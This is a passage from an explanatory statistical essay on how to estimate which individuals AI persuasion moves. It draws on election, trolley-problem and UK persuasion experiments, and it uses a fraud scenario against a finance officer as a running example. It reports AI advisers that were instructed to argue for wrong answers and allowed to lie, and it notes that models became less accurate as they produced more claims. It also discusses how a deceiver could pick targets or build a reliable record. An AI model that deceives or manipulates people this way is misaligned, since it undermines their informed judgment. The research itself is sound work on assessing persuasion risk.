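Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace these limits to a question from Kolmogorov. Makarov and Rüschendorf answered it independently in 1982, and Fan and Park applied the answer to treatment effects in 2010. Fan and Park's version has F0 where the formula above has G0. This makes no difference on a smooth scale, but it does when many people give the same answer, and Zhang and Richardson show that the earlier limits can then be needlessly wide. In the donation example, with δ set to 0, Fan and Park's version puts the upper limit on the share of people the conversation won over at 100%, while counting put it at 15%.

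Suppose that ratings of the tax proposal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, centred on 50 without the conversation and on 53 with it. The exposed group's ratings are then distributed exactly as if everybody had moved up 3 points, yet as many as 25% of people could have moved up by more than 60 points. (The largest value of F1(y) − F0(y − 60) is 0.873 − 0.127 = 0.746, at y = 81.5.) Reaching that upper limit would require a quarter of the participants to jump from low ratings to high ones while the others moved down and filled the gaps. The lower limit on the share who moved towards the chatbot's position at all is about 5%.

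A large field experiment shows how wide such limits are with real data. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,500 clients of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. Some had the usual flexible loan, while others had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a small fee for missing one. The fixed schedule lowered borrowers' costs by 19% on average, but only 11% of the clients who had a choice picked it, and the researchers wondered whether it might be bad for many of the rest. Fan and Park's limits put the share of borrowers whose costs rose at between 4% and 72%. Without further assumptions, the experiment therefore establishes little more than that at least 28% of borrowers saved money.

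Sampling error accounts for very little of the range's width, since each end is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The range would be nearly as wide with ten times as many borrowers.

DiTraglia and colleagues get a much more precise answer, that around 90% of borrowers save money, by assuming rank invariance. This means that everybody keeps their place in the order, so the borrower with the tenth-highest cost under one contract would also have the tenth-highest under the other. The assumption is strong for loans and worse for persuasion, because it rules out the large individual changes in question. If 5% of participants jump from firm opposition to firm support, they overtake most of the people in the middle. A researcher who assumes rank invariance has ruled out such jumps, and will conclude from the shifted bell curve that everybody moved 3 points.

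A better way to narrow the range is to predict each person's rating from what she reported beforehand. In *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, Fava (2026) subtracts such a prediction from both of a person's possible outcomes. Her individual effect stays the same because the prediction cancels out, but the adjusted ratings vary far less, which tightens the limits. Fava applied this method to five trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) that had found no average effect. The minimum share of people who gained from easier credit ranged from 2.9% to 26.1% across the trials, and the minimum share who lost by it ranged from 2.8% to 26.0%.

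Persuasion experiments can help determine how many people changed their views by a large amount, because participants rate the issue before the conversation. Suppose the first rating predicts the last one with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 25, and the exposed group looks as though everybody had moved 3 points. The upper limit on the share who moved by more than 60 points then falls from 25% to about 0.4%. If 5% had actually moved 60 points, the data would show it. With the same 10-point standard deviation, at least 2.8% of people must then have moved by more than 30 points, with no assumption about backward movement. Without the first rating, that lower limit is practically zero. Anyone who wants to know about large individual changes should therefore ask the developer for the distribution of changes in both groups, which the developer already has, as well as the average.

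These calculations treat the spread of ratings as known, but a real study has only a sample. To test a claim such as "at most ten exposed people moved by more than 20 points", Kim and colleagues look for the individual effects that fit the claim and make the results least surprising. If random assignment would rarely produce the results even with those effects, they reject the claim. A test that gives extra weight to the highest ratings is good at finding a few large effects but can be poor at finding the typical effect, so they combine several tests. In an experiment on training teachers, their combined test suggested that about half of the trained teachers benefited, while a single badly chosen test would have suggested that only a small minority did.

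### Comparing the spread of the two groups

A quicker check compares the variance, the square of the standard deviation, in the two groups. If everybody moves by the same amount, the ratings slide along the scale together and their variance doesn't change. If people move by different amounts, it usually does. The exact relation is:

variance with exposure = variance without + variance of the individual effects + 2 × covariance of the effects with the unexposed ratings

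The covariance measures whether people who would have given high ratings move more or less than others. We can assume for now that it is zero, meaning that effects are uncorrelated with the starting score, and that the comparison group has a standard deviation of 25, or a variance of 625. If everybody moves 3 points, the exposed group's variance is also 625. If 5% of people move 60 points and the rest do not move, the variance of the effects is 0.05 × 0.95 × 60² = 171, and the exposed group's variance rises to 796.

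An ordinary study with 1,000 people in each group could easily detect that rise of 171 in the variance. The standard error would be about 45, using the formula in *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, a psychotherapy study that used the same check. But if only 0.1% of people move 60 points, the variance rises by 3.6, to just under 629, and detecting that reliably would take something like 950,000 people in each group. Even the 5% case is beyond a typical clinical trial of a hundred or two patients. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, recommend pooling many trials, because the check has little power in a single one.

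The check measures how widely the effects vary, not the shape of their distribution. A variance of 171 is a standard deviation of 13 points, and bell-shaped effects with that spread would put fewer than one person in 100,000 above 60. Whatever the shape, the variance limits how many people can have large effects, even if some people move backwards. By Cantelli's inequality, effects with mean m and variance V can exceed t for at most V / (V + (t − m)²) of people. Here that is 171 / (171 + 57²), which is 5% again. If a study with 1,000 people in each group found no difference in variance, an increase of up to about 78 would still be within its margin of error, which would allow up to 2.3% of people to have moved 60 points.

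All of this depends on the covariance being zero, which is unlikely on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. Only people who start at 40 or below can rise 60 points on a 0–100 scale. If the comparison group averages 50, the people who move that far must start below average, so the covariance is negative. Moving them pulls in the bottom of the distribution while stretching the top. Suppose one person in twenty moves 60 points, and these people start at 20 on average. The covariance is then −90, and the exposed group's variance is 625 + 171 − 180 = 616, slightly below the comparison group's 625. Even if they all started at exactly 40, the variance would reach only 736.

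The ceiling can also shrink the spread of scores even when the chatbot pushes everybody equally hard, because someone at 99 can rise only one more point. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* makes the general point that where a scale's mean and spread are linked, a treatment that shifts the mean will also change the spread.

Mills and colleagues work through a case where the variance fell. In a trial of online therapy for depression, the treated patients ended with a standard deviation of 11.2 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, against 13.5 for patients on the waiting list. The likely reason is that the therapy helped the most depressed patients most, which brought the scores closer together. The difference shrank when the researchers took the patients' initial scores into account. Here a smaller spread was itself a sign that effects differed.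 (Mills and colleagues write as though differing effects always change the variance, but in the example with 616 the two forces almost cancel.)

When both groups have a standard deviation of 25, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anything from 0 to 50, depending on how strongly people's ratings with exposure correlate with their ratings without it. *Do all individuals benefit equally from non‐surgical periodontal therapy?*, an analysis of gum treatment trials, takes what seems the honest approach by reporting how the spread of effects changes under different assumed correlations.

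Similar variances in the treated and control groups are weak evidence that people respond alike. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* found that only 5.3% of the trials it reviewed had clearly more variance in the treated group, and 9.1% had clearly less. Most treatments may work about equally well for everybody, but most trials are too small to establish this by comparing variances. Even in a large trial, the comparison can miss a small group of people with large effects if they were the ones with the most room to move.

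*Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2014) presents a test for whether a treatment's effect differs between people, without relying on a model of the outcome. The test can also look for variation that measured traits don't explain. It requires the average effect, which researchers can only estimate, and the paper offers a way to deal with this. Applied to a national study of Head Start, an American preschool programme, the test found significant variation that measured traits did not explain. A positive result like this is evidence that effects differ, but a negative result can't rule out that participants swapped places while the bell curve of outcomes stayed the same.

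### Measuring the same person repeatedly

The methods described so far compare different people. Measuring the same person several times can show things that comparing groups can't, such as how much her answers vary. If her rating changes by 15 points from one week to the next for no apparent reason, a 20-point rise after a conversation is weak evidence that the conversation persuaded her. Averaging four ratings instead of using one halves the random part of this variation.

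Repeating the conversations reveals more about individuals. Suppose each participant has ten conversations on different issues, five randomly assigned to be persuasive and five to be neutral. The difference between her average persuasive and neutral results estimates how much she tends to move. If chance variation has a standard deviation of 10 points per conversation, the estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points, which is too large to distinguish someone who moves 3 points from someone who doesn't move. But a participant who moves 60 points every time would stand out clearly. The design is therefore best at finding people who move a lot, whom the average can hide.

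It also measures how much people differ without any assumption about the covariance. Chance accounts for a variance of 40 in the estimates here (the square of 6.3). If their variance across participants is 211, the other 171 is real variation between people. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, recommends this approach, using statistical models that separate differences in effect between people from fluctuation within each person. The review treats a comparison of variances only as a screening test, partly because dropouts from one group can also change the variance.

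If 5% of conversations move somebody by 60 points, then either the same 5% of people move every time, or everybody has a one in twenty chance of moving each time. In the first case, the chatbot can't move the other 95% that far, and the finance officer is probably one of them. In the second, it could eventually move anyone that far, and the officer's protection depends on how many attempts she will put up with. Only repeated conversations with the same people can show which case is closer to the truth, because the two look identical when each person has a single conversation.

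Estimating one person's susceptibility from ten conversations on different issues requires several assumptions. Conversations on different issues interfere with each other less than two about the same issue, since hearing a case for a tax doesn't spoil a case about housing. But a participant still learns how the chatbot argues, and she may become bored or wary. Researchers can look for this by randomising the order and comparing early conversations with late ones. They must also assume that susceptibility is fairly steady, so that a person's responses to five issues predict her response to a sixth, and that people who complete all ten conversations resemble those who leave. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people held fewer than three conversations each on average, too few to learn much about any one person.

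Ten conversations about policy would in any case estimate how the officer responds to arguments about policy, not how she responds to forged invoices.

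## Who is moved more: measured differences between people

Nobody can measure the effect on the finance officer directly, so researchers usually measure it on people like her. They divide participants by a trait such as age or party and estimate each group's **subgroup effect**, the average effect among its members. If the subgroup effects differ a lot, the trait may indicate **susceptibility**, a person's tendency to be moved more than others by the same attempt at influence.

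The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people from different groups move in the same direction by similar amounts. The book reanalyses survey experiments where people received arguments or information about political issues. Democrats and Republicans start far apart and finish about as far apart, with both a little closer to whatever the message argued for. The opposing view is that some people are much more susceptible than others, and that the average mixes them with a majority who hardly move.

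These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Coppock's claim is about group averages. The average opinions of two parties could shift in the same direction by the same amount while each party contained the same small share of people who move a great deal. A persuader would then be unable to use someone's party to predict whether that person is one of them.

### Evidence that groups move alike

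The largest AI experiments on this point took place around elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked people in the US, Canada and Poland to rate their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100. Each person then talked with an AI model that argued for one of them, chosen at random, and gave a new rating. Among 2,306 Americans, those who had talked with the pro-Trump model ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris model. The corresponding gap was about 10 points in both Canada and Poland.

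People's original preferences made little difference to this gap. In Canada, it was 1.1 points wider for each standard deviation a voter initially leaned towards Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative candidate. In Poland, it was 2.1 points wider for each standard deviation towards Karol Nawrocki. Neither figure was statistically significant. The American figure was significant but only 0.8 points per standard deviation towards Trump, so the gap was about 3.7 points for a typical Trump supporter and 2.1 for a typical Harris supporter.

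That is only weak support for Coppock's view, because the data are also consistent with people being moved by different amounts. For Canadian voters one standard deviation to either side of the average, the confidence interval includes effects of about 13.8 points on one side and 6.3 on the other.

The comparison also adds together the pull from two opposing models, so Harris and Trump supporters could show the same gap between models even if each group responded only to the other side's model. Lin and colleagues report something close to this in the US, where the models changed candidate preference mostly among people who opposed the model's candidate. People who already supported the candidate became more likely to vote. The researchers had instructed the models to treat supporters and opponents differently. Harris and Trump supporters therefore look alike in the totals partly because two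 different effects happened to be of similar size.

An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics gives a cleaner test of whether people move in the direction of an argument. The model argued against the view of anyone who felt strongly. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Even people with firm views moved, on average, in the direction of the argument, which supports half of Coppock's thesis. The results give less support to the other half, that the amounts are similar, though there were only 99 strong opponents and the two groups heard opposite arguments.

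A difference between groups may also reflect how much room they had to move. Compared with the pro-Trump model, the pro-Harris model increased her supporters' likelihood of voting by 5.2 points among those who started out less than certain to vote, and by 0.5 points among those who had already put their chances at 100%. It would be odd to call the first group more susceptible, since the second group's stated chances could not rise any further.

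### Evidence that some people are easier to move

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with right answers to look for susceptible people. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

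The adviser was an AI model in most cases. It was told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and was allowed to make false statements. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The last three columns of the table show how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

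| Experiment | Participants | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | one they were unsure of | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | one they were unsure of | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | the one they were surest of, and right about | yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | the same | no | 38% | | 48% |
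| 4, AI adviser | 140 US adults | one they were sure of | yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | 123 US adults | one they were sure of | yes | 51% | 45% | |

In the third experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people who got no feedback, even though these people had started out right and 95% confident on average. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. When people instead saw only a message stating the same wrong answer, 16% adopted it. The conversation therefore added about 32 percentage points, and few people would have switched on their own.

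In the first three experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. For each standard deviation higher a person scored, the adviser's chance of success was 3.9 percentage points higher. The relationship was weak and inconsistent within each experiment and became clear only when the researchers pooled all three. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, when some had just learned that the adviser had misled them, which may have affected how gullible they said they were.

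Of the questionnaire's ten subscales, need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, had the clearest link to persuasion. People who scored high on it were harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first but were no harder to talk out of their answers.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, a study in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants used a slider to report how much it had changed their opinion. The researchers started with 58 features of the person and the conversation and predicted these reports with a random forest, which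 averages the predictions of many decision trees. The best set of features accounted for 34% of the variance in reported change. People reported more change if they trusted AI models more, or were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking.

The paper's title overstates what this design can show. Every participant talked with a model, so there is no comparison group, and a participant's report that she changed her mind does not measure the model's effect on her. Carrillo and colleagues suggest reading these reports as a subjective sense of having been influenced. Participants' conviction in their initial arguments mostly stayed the same from week to week.

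Unlike the large one-off experiments, the project measured the same people repeatedly. A second model, using only the measured features, accounted for 17% of the variance in reported opinion change. Adding a separate baseline for each participant raised this to 55%. So about 38% of the variance comes from lasting differences between people that the features missed, and the remaining 45% from changes in the same person from one week to the next, plus noise. This is evidence that the same people tend to report more change each time, but some of the lasting difference may arise because some people habitually drag sliders further to the right.

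Age may also matter. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their answer, and answered again. In the switch version, 39% of older participants and 23% of students reversed their judgment. In the footbridge version, 41% of older participants and 32% of students did.

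The overall age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though older people's ratings moved significantly further in the switch version. No group answered twice without hearing a counterargument, so older participants may simply have been less consistent. The groups also differed in experience as well as age, since 84% of the students had used an AI model before, compared with 12% of the older people.

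The studies do not agree on who is easier to move:

| Trait | Finding | Conflicting finding |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys effortful thinking | Reported more opinion change (Carrillo and colleagues) | Resisted the adviser better (Jones and colleagues) |
| Older | Tended to reverse more often (Tamura and colleagues) | Moved less, in Poland (Lin and colleagues) |
| Trusts AI more | Moved more, in Canada (Lin and colleagues); reported more change (Carrillo and colleagues) | No relation to reversals (Tamura and colleagues) |
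| Unsure of this particular answer | Easier to move (Jones and colleagues; Tamura and colleagues, in the switch version) | |

Some of the conflicting results may be compatible. People who like thinking hard might be quicker to spot a false argument about physics and also more willing to say that an interesting conversation about climate change affected them. But this explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and one could probably have explained the opposite results just as easily.

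Confidence in the particular answer is the only predictor here that pointed in the same direction in both studies that measured it, and it reflects a person's state on one question more than her character. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were initially right switched to the AI's wrong answer 82% of the time if they had been 50% confident and 60% of the time if they had been 90% confident. Feedback made a larger difference, cutting the always-wrong adviser's success rate from 48% to 21%. Both differences are several times larger than the 3.9 points associated with one standard deviation on the susceptibility scale.

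If this carries over to the finance officer, her personality matters less than how sure she is about this supplier and this invoice, and whether she finds out quickly when a message has misled her. The adviser's record also matters, and a patient persuader could build a good one deliberately. Among students who got feedback, an AI that had been right four times in a row talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they were sure of.

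### Predicting one person from a trait

Suppose the adviser succeeds with 60% of people overall. At 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation on the susceptibility scale, it succeeds with about 64% of people one standard deviation above average and 56% of people one standard deviation below. Knowing the officer's score would hardly change an estimate of the adviser's chance of persuading her. If an employer trained only the half of its staff who scored above average, about 47 of every 100 people the adviser persuaded would come from the untrained half.

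The squared slope divided by the outcome's variance gives the share of variance that the scale explains. A yes-or-no outcome with a 60% success rate has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so a slope of 0.039 explains 0.039² / 0.24, or about 0.6%, of the variance. A relationship this weak can still be real, and useful for choosing among a million people, even though it explains almost none of the variation among them.

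Talk2AI's model explains a far larger share of the variance, 34%, but because variance is measured in squared units, this reduces the typical error by only about 19%. The typical error that remains is the original standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance explained. With an R² of 0.34, that factor is 0.81. Carrillo and colleagues report a typical error of 25 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that guessing the average for everyone would typically have been off by about 31. If their model predicts that a participant will report 50 points of change, the participant's actual answer will often be below 25 or above 75. Halving the typical error would take an R² of 0.75.

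The 34% may be too high. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. If data from a participant's first three weeks could be used for training and data from her fourth for testing, the model could partly identify her from her age, education and personality scores and predict that she would answer as before, which it couldn't do for somebody new.

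Rare large effects are even harder to predict. In the first section's example, a chatbot moves five people in a thousand by 60 points. Suppose people with some very informative trait are three times as likely as average to be among the five. Then only 1.5% of people with the trait are highly movable, so a fraudster gains little by learning that a particular officer has it.

### Why subgroup findings are fragile

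It takes far more people to show that two subgroups respond differently than to show that a chatbot has an effect at all. Suppose N people take part, half of them talk with the chatbot, and ratings have a standard deviation of σ in every group. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

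Now divide the participants into two equal subgroups, say younger and older. There are four groups of N/4 people, because each age group has some who talked with the chatbot and some who didn't. The quantity of interest is the effect among older people minus the effect among younger people, which statisticians call an interaction. All four means contribute their chance errors to it:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

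So the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

If the average effect is 3 points and the standard deviation is 25, a study needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If older people move 3.75 points and younger people 2.25, the difference between them is half the average effect, and a study needs about 35,000 people to have the same chance of detecting it. Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces both numbers, but detecting the difference still takes 16 times as many people.

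Uncommon traits require even larger samples. If only 10% of people have a trait, detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect takes about 44 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. This is a problem because the people of most interest tend to belong to small groups.

None of the studies described here is near these numbers. Lin and colleagues had 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, and tested several versions of the persuasive conversation in each country. Jones and colleagues based their estimate for the susceptibility scale on roughly 600 conversations, and Tamura and colleagues had 130 participants. The gap between 23% and 39% in the switch version is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about zero to 32 percentage points.

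A small study can miss a real difference or exaggerate it. Suppose the study with 2,200 people tests for the age difference of 1.5 points. The standard error of the interaction is about 2.1, so the estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 4.2 points, nearly three times the true difference. This happens about one time in ten. At that threshold, older people would appear to move 5.1 points and younger people 0.9. Readers would conclude that the chatbot works almost entirely on older people, although it works on both groups and only somewhat better on the older one.

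Testing many traits also makes false positives more likely. A trait that makes no difference has a 5% chance of looking significant at the usual threshold. If 20 such traits are tested, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant, assuming the tests are independent. Cautious researchers therefore require stronger evidence when they run more tests. Jones and colleagues tested ten subscales. After correction, need for cognition still significantly predicted changes in confidence, but it narrowly missed significance for whether the adviser succeeded, as its p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.054. A positive attitude to advertising was also a significant predictor before the correction, but not after it.

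Tamura and colleagues compared the cognitive scores of people who reversed their judgment with those of people who didn't, separately for each age group in each dilemma. One of the four comparisons reached significance, with a p-value of 0.05; older people who reversed on the footbridge dilemma had scored lower than those who didn't. If cognitive ability made no difference, at least one of four such tests would reach that threshold about 19% of the time. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses beforehand and describe the tests as exploratory.

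In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues looked for traits that predict who is moved more, using a method called a causal forest. It grows many decision trees, each of which repeatedly divides participants by whichever trait best separates large effects from small ones. It then estimates the effects using participants who were left out of that search, which protects against mistaking noise for a pattern. General trust in AI ranked highest of 19 characteristics in Canada, and age ranked highest of 18 in Poland. The researchers counted a trait as important if the trees used it more than the average trait, but some traits will always be above average, even if none of them matters. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the difference between the two countries suggests treating it as a source of hypotheses for the next experiment.

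Studies too small to detect differences between groups will often report that persuasion shifts them all in the same direction by similar amounts, while studies that test many traits will often find, by chance, a type of person who seems especially easy to persuade. A developer who cites a lack of significant subgroup differences as evidence that no group is at special risk would need to show how small a difference the study could have detected.

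### Differences between people and differences between studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared messages by AI models with messages by humans. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The 12 estimates from these studies varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce (I², a measure of heterogeneity). The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI models beat champion debaters.

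The heterogeneity figure describes how the 12 estimates differ, and each estimate is an average, so the figure isn't evidence that people vary greatly in how persuadable they are. If an old model moved everybody by 2 points in one study and a new model moved everybody by 8 in another, the heterogeneity between the studies would be very high, even though no two people in the same study differed. If the same small share of people moved a great deal in every study and the rest didn't move, the averages would agree and the heterogeneity would be close to zero.

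The variation in the meta-analysis most likely comes from differences in how the studies were done. They used different models, some used a single message and others a conversation, and the subjects ranged from vaccination to quiz questions. None of these factors made a significant difference on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but that calculation fits five factors to 12 estimates. It also makes GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 look more persuasive than the later GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the statistical model may be fitting noise.

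Comparing traits across studies can cause the same confusion. Older people moved less than younger people in the Polish election experiment and tended to move more in the trolley experiment, but the experiments differed in country, subject and format. The Polish participants argued back and forth with a model about their own election, while the Japanese participants in the trolley experiment read a recorded text aloud. Comparing the two doesn't show whether age has a different effect in different places or whether one of the results is wrong. To learn that, researchers would have to vary the subject and the format within a single study that includes people of all ages.

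### Whether officials or trained staff took part

None of these studies reports testing susceptibility among officials or staff trained to resist deception. Jones and colleagues recruited psychology students at one American university, and then American adults through Prolific. Tamura and colleagues recruited students and retirement-age residents in Japan. Every study in the meta-analysis recruited its participants through Prolific or one of two similar services. Talk2AI used a commercial panel of Italian adults and recorded their work only as self-employed, employee, gig worker or unemployed.

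The thousands of participants will have included some civil servants and accountants, since they sign up for paid surveys too. But they took part as private individuals, discussing politics or physics, and the analyses did not separate them from other participants. In the experiments described so far, the only people chosen for their professional skill were the debaters and canvassers who did the persuading.

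It isn't clear whether professionals would be easier or harder to persuade. An experienced officer knows what a normal invoice looks like and will probably be surer of her judgment, and confident people were harder to persuade. But students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting false arguments about it, though this is weak evidence about professionals because only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced" and nobody checked them. An officer also handles many genuine requests a day and is right to approve nearly all of them. This gives real suppliers the kind of good record that made the AI adviser so persuasive, and anyone who successfully impersonates a supplier benefits from that record.

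## Whether knowing the target makes influence stronger

Personality scores and similar traits were poor predictors of who is easy to persuade. But finding easy targets is only one of three ways a persuader can use information about people.

Choosing whom to approach helps a campaign, which can skip voters whose minds are made up, but it adds nothing to influence over a person who has already been chosen. It also helps a fraudster who needs only one of several people to comply. Suppose ten officers could each approve his forged invoice, and nine would do so 1% of the time and the tenth 11% of the time. His chance is 2% if he picks an officer at random and 11% if he knows which one is most likely to approve it.

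Personalisation means changing a message based on information about its recipient. For a chosen person, it adds the difference in effect on her between the message that works best on her and the one that works best on people in general.

A persuader can also adapt within one conversation or over a longer acquaintance, without knowing anything about the officer beforehand. If she objects that this supplier never writes on a Friday, he can invent a reason for the hurry. Adapting probably matters most to someone pursuing one person, because it lets him recover from a bad first guess and he can't switch to an easier target.

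### How much fitting the message could add

People can differ enormously in how easily they move without giving a persuader any reason to personalise. Suppose argument A moves one person by 60 points and argument B moves her by 30, while A moves a second person by 2 points and B moves him by 1. A is the better argument for both of them, so the persuader should use A on everybody. Personalisation pays only when different arguments work best on different people. If τ(m) is a person's individual effect from message m, the most that perfect personalisation can add is:

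E[max τ(m)] − max E[τ(m)]

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that moves her most, and the second is the average effect when everybody gets the single message that has the largest effect on average.

Suppose that argument A moves half of the population by 12 points and the other half by 4, and that argument B does the reverse. Either argument moves people by 8 points on average. Giving each person the more effective one would move everyone by 12, a gain of 4 points. But the persuader has to guess from a profile which half a person belongs to. If the guess is right 55% of the time, the average effect is 0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × 4 = 8.4 points, a gain of only 0.4.

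A small gain from personalisation could therefore mean that the same arguments suit nearly everybody, or that the profile doesn't predict well which arguments suit which people. In either case, a small group of people could still be far easier to persuade than the rest.

### The large UK study

The biggest test of personalisation is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study of more than 42,000 British participants whose results Simon accepts as real. The researchers recruited people through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025 for three experiments, and many took part in more than one.

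As in the 2026 comparison with debaters, participants rated a political position before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Here each participant also wrote a short explanation of her view before one of 19 AI models argued for the position. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and the experiments covered 707 issues. The researchers randomly varied four things that might make a model more persuasive:

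- **Size.** The largest models had used more than ten thousand times as much computing power in training as the smallest.
- **Extra training.** In one method, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move the participant, given the conversation so far. The system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction.
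- **Instructions.** Some models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Others had instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values or to give plenty of facts, among other strategies.
- **Personalisation.** In the first experiment, some models received the participant's first rating and her written explanation. In the later ones, the extra training also drew on nine further items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in her view and how much the issue mattered to her.

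| Change | Gain (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Instruction to give facts, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |

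Without personalisation, the models moved people by 8.5 points, and giving them a profile of the person increased that by about 5%. The researchers estimated the gain separately for 11 combinations of experiment, type of model and training, and it never exceeded one point. By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people.

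The abstract says that extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure comes from the smallest model in the second experiment, which went from 5.9 to 9.0 points. For commercial models, the gain from the reward model is hard to distinguish from the gain from personalisation.

Here too, the most persuasive conversations had the most checkable claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions. A profile may add so little because, even without one, a model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes will probably include the ones that matter to a particular listener.

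Claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations whose settings they expected to be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

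Two details of the design affect what the 0.43 points mean. The profile, though thin in some respects, included the person's own reasons for her view, which is about the most useful information a debater could have. The model without a profile could still read everything the participant typed. The study therefore measured what a profile adds when the persuader is already adapting to the participant's messages.

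The effect of adapting to the person is harder to isolate. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5's conversations moved people 3.6 points more than its written messages. But a conversation also contains more claims and takes more of the person's time. The reward model's gain is ambiguous too, because the model may have picked replies that suited this participant at this moment or replies that would have worked on anybody.

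Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that their results support theories in which different people respond to different messages in much the same way. That is reasonable, but the average gain would also be 0.4 points if people differed a great deal and the persuader guessed right 55% of the time. The small average limits how many people the profile could have made much easier to persuade. If the profile never made a conversation less persuasive, at most about 2% of people moved 20 points further because of it (0.43/20).

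### Results that seemed to show more

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit. They had 900 people debate a set topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. They assigned sides at random. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

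People had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view when they debated GPT-4 with the six facts than when they debated another person and neither knew anything about the other. This means that when GPT-4 with the facts and a human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Compared with the same human debates, the odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the facts and 16% lower for humans with the facts, but both differences could be due to chance.

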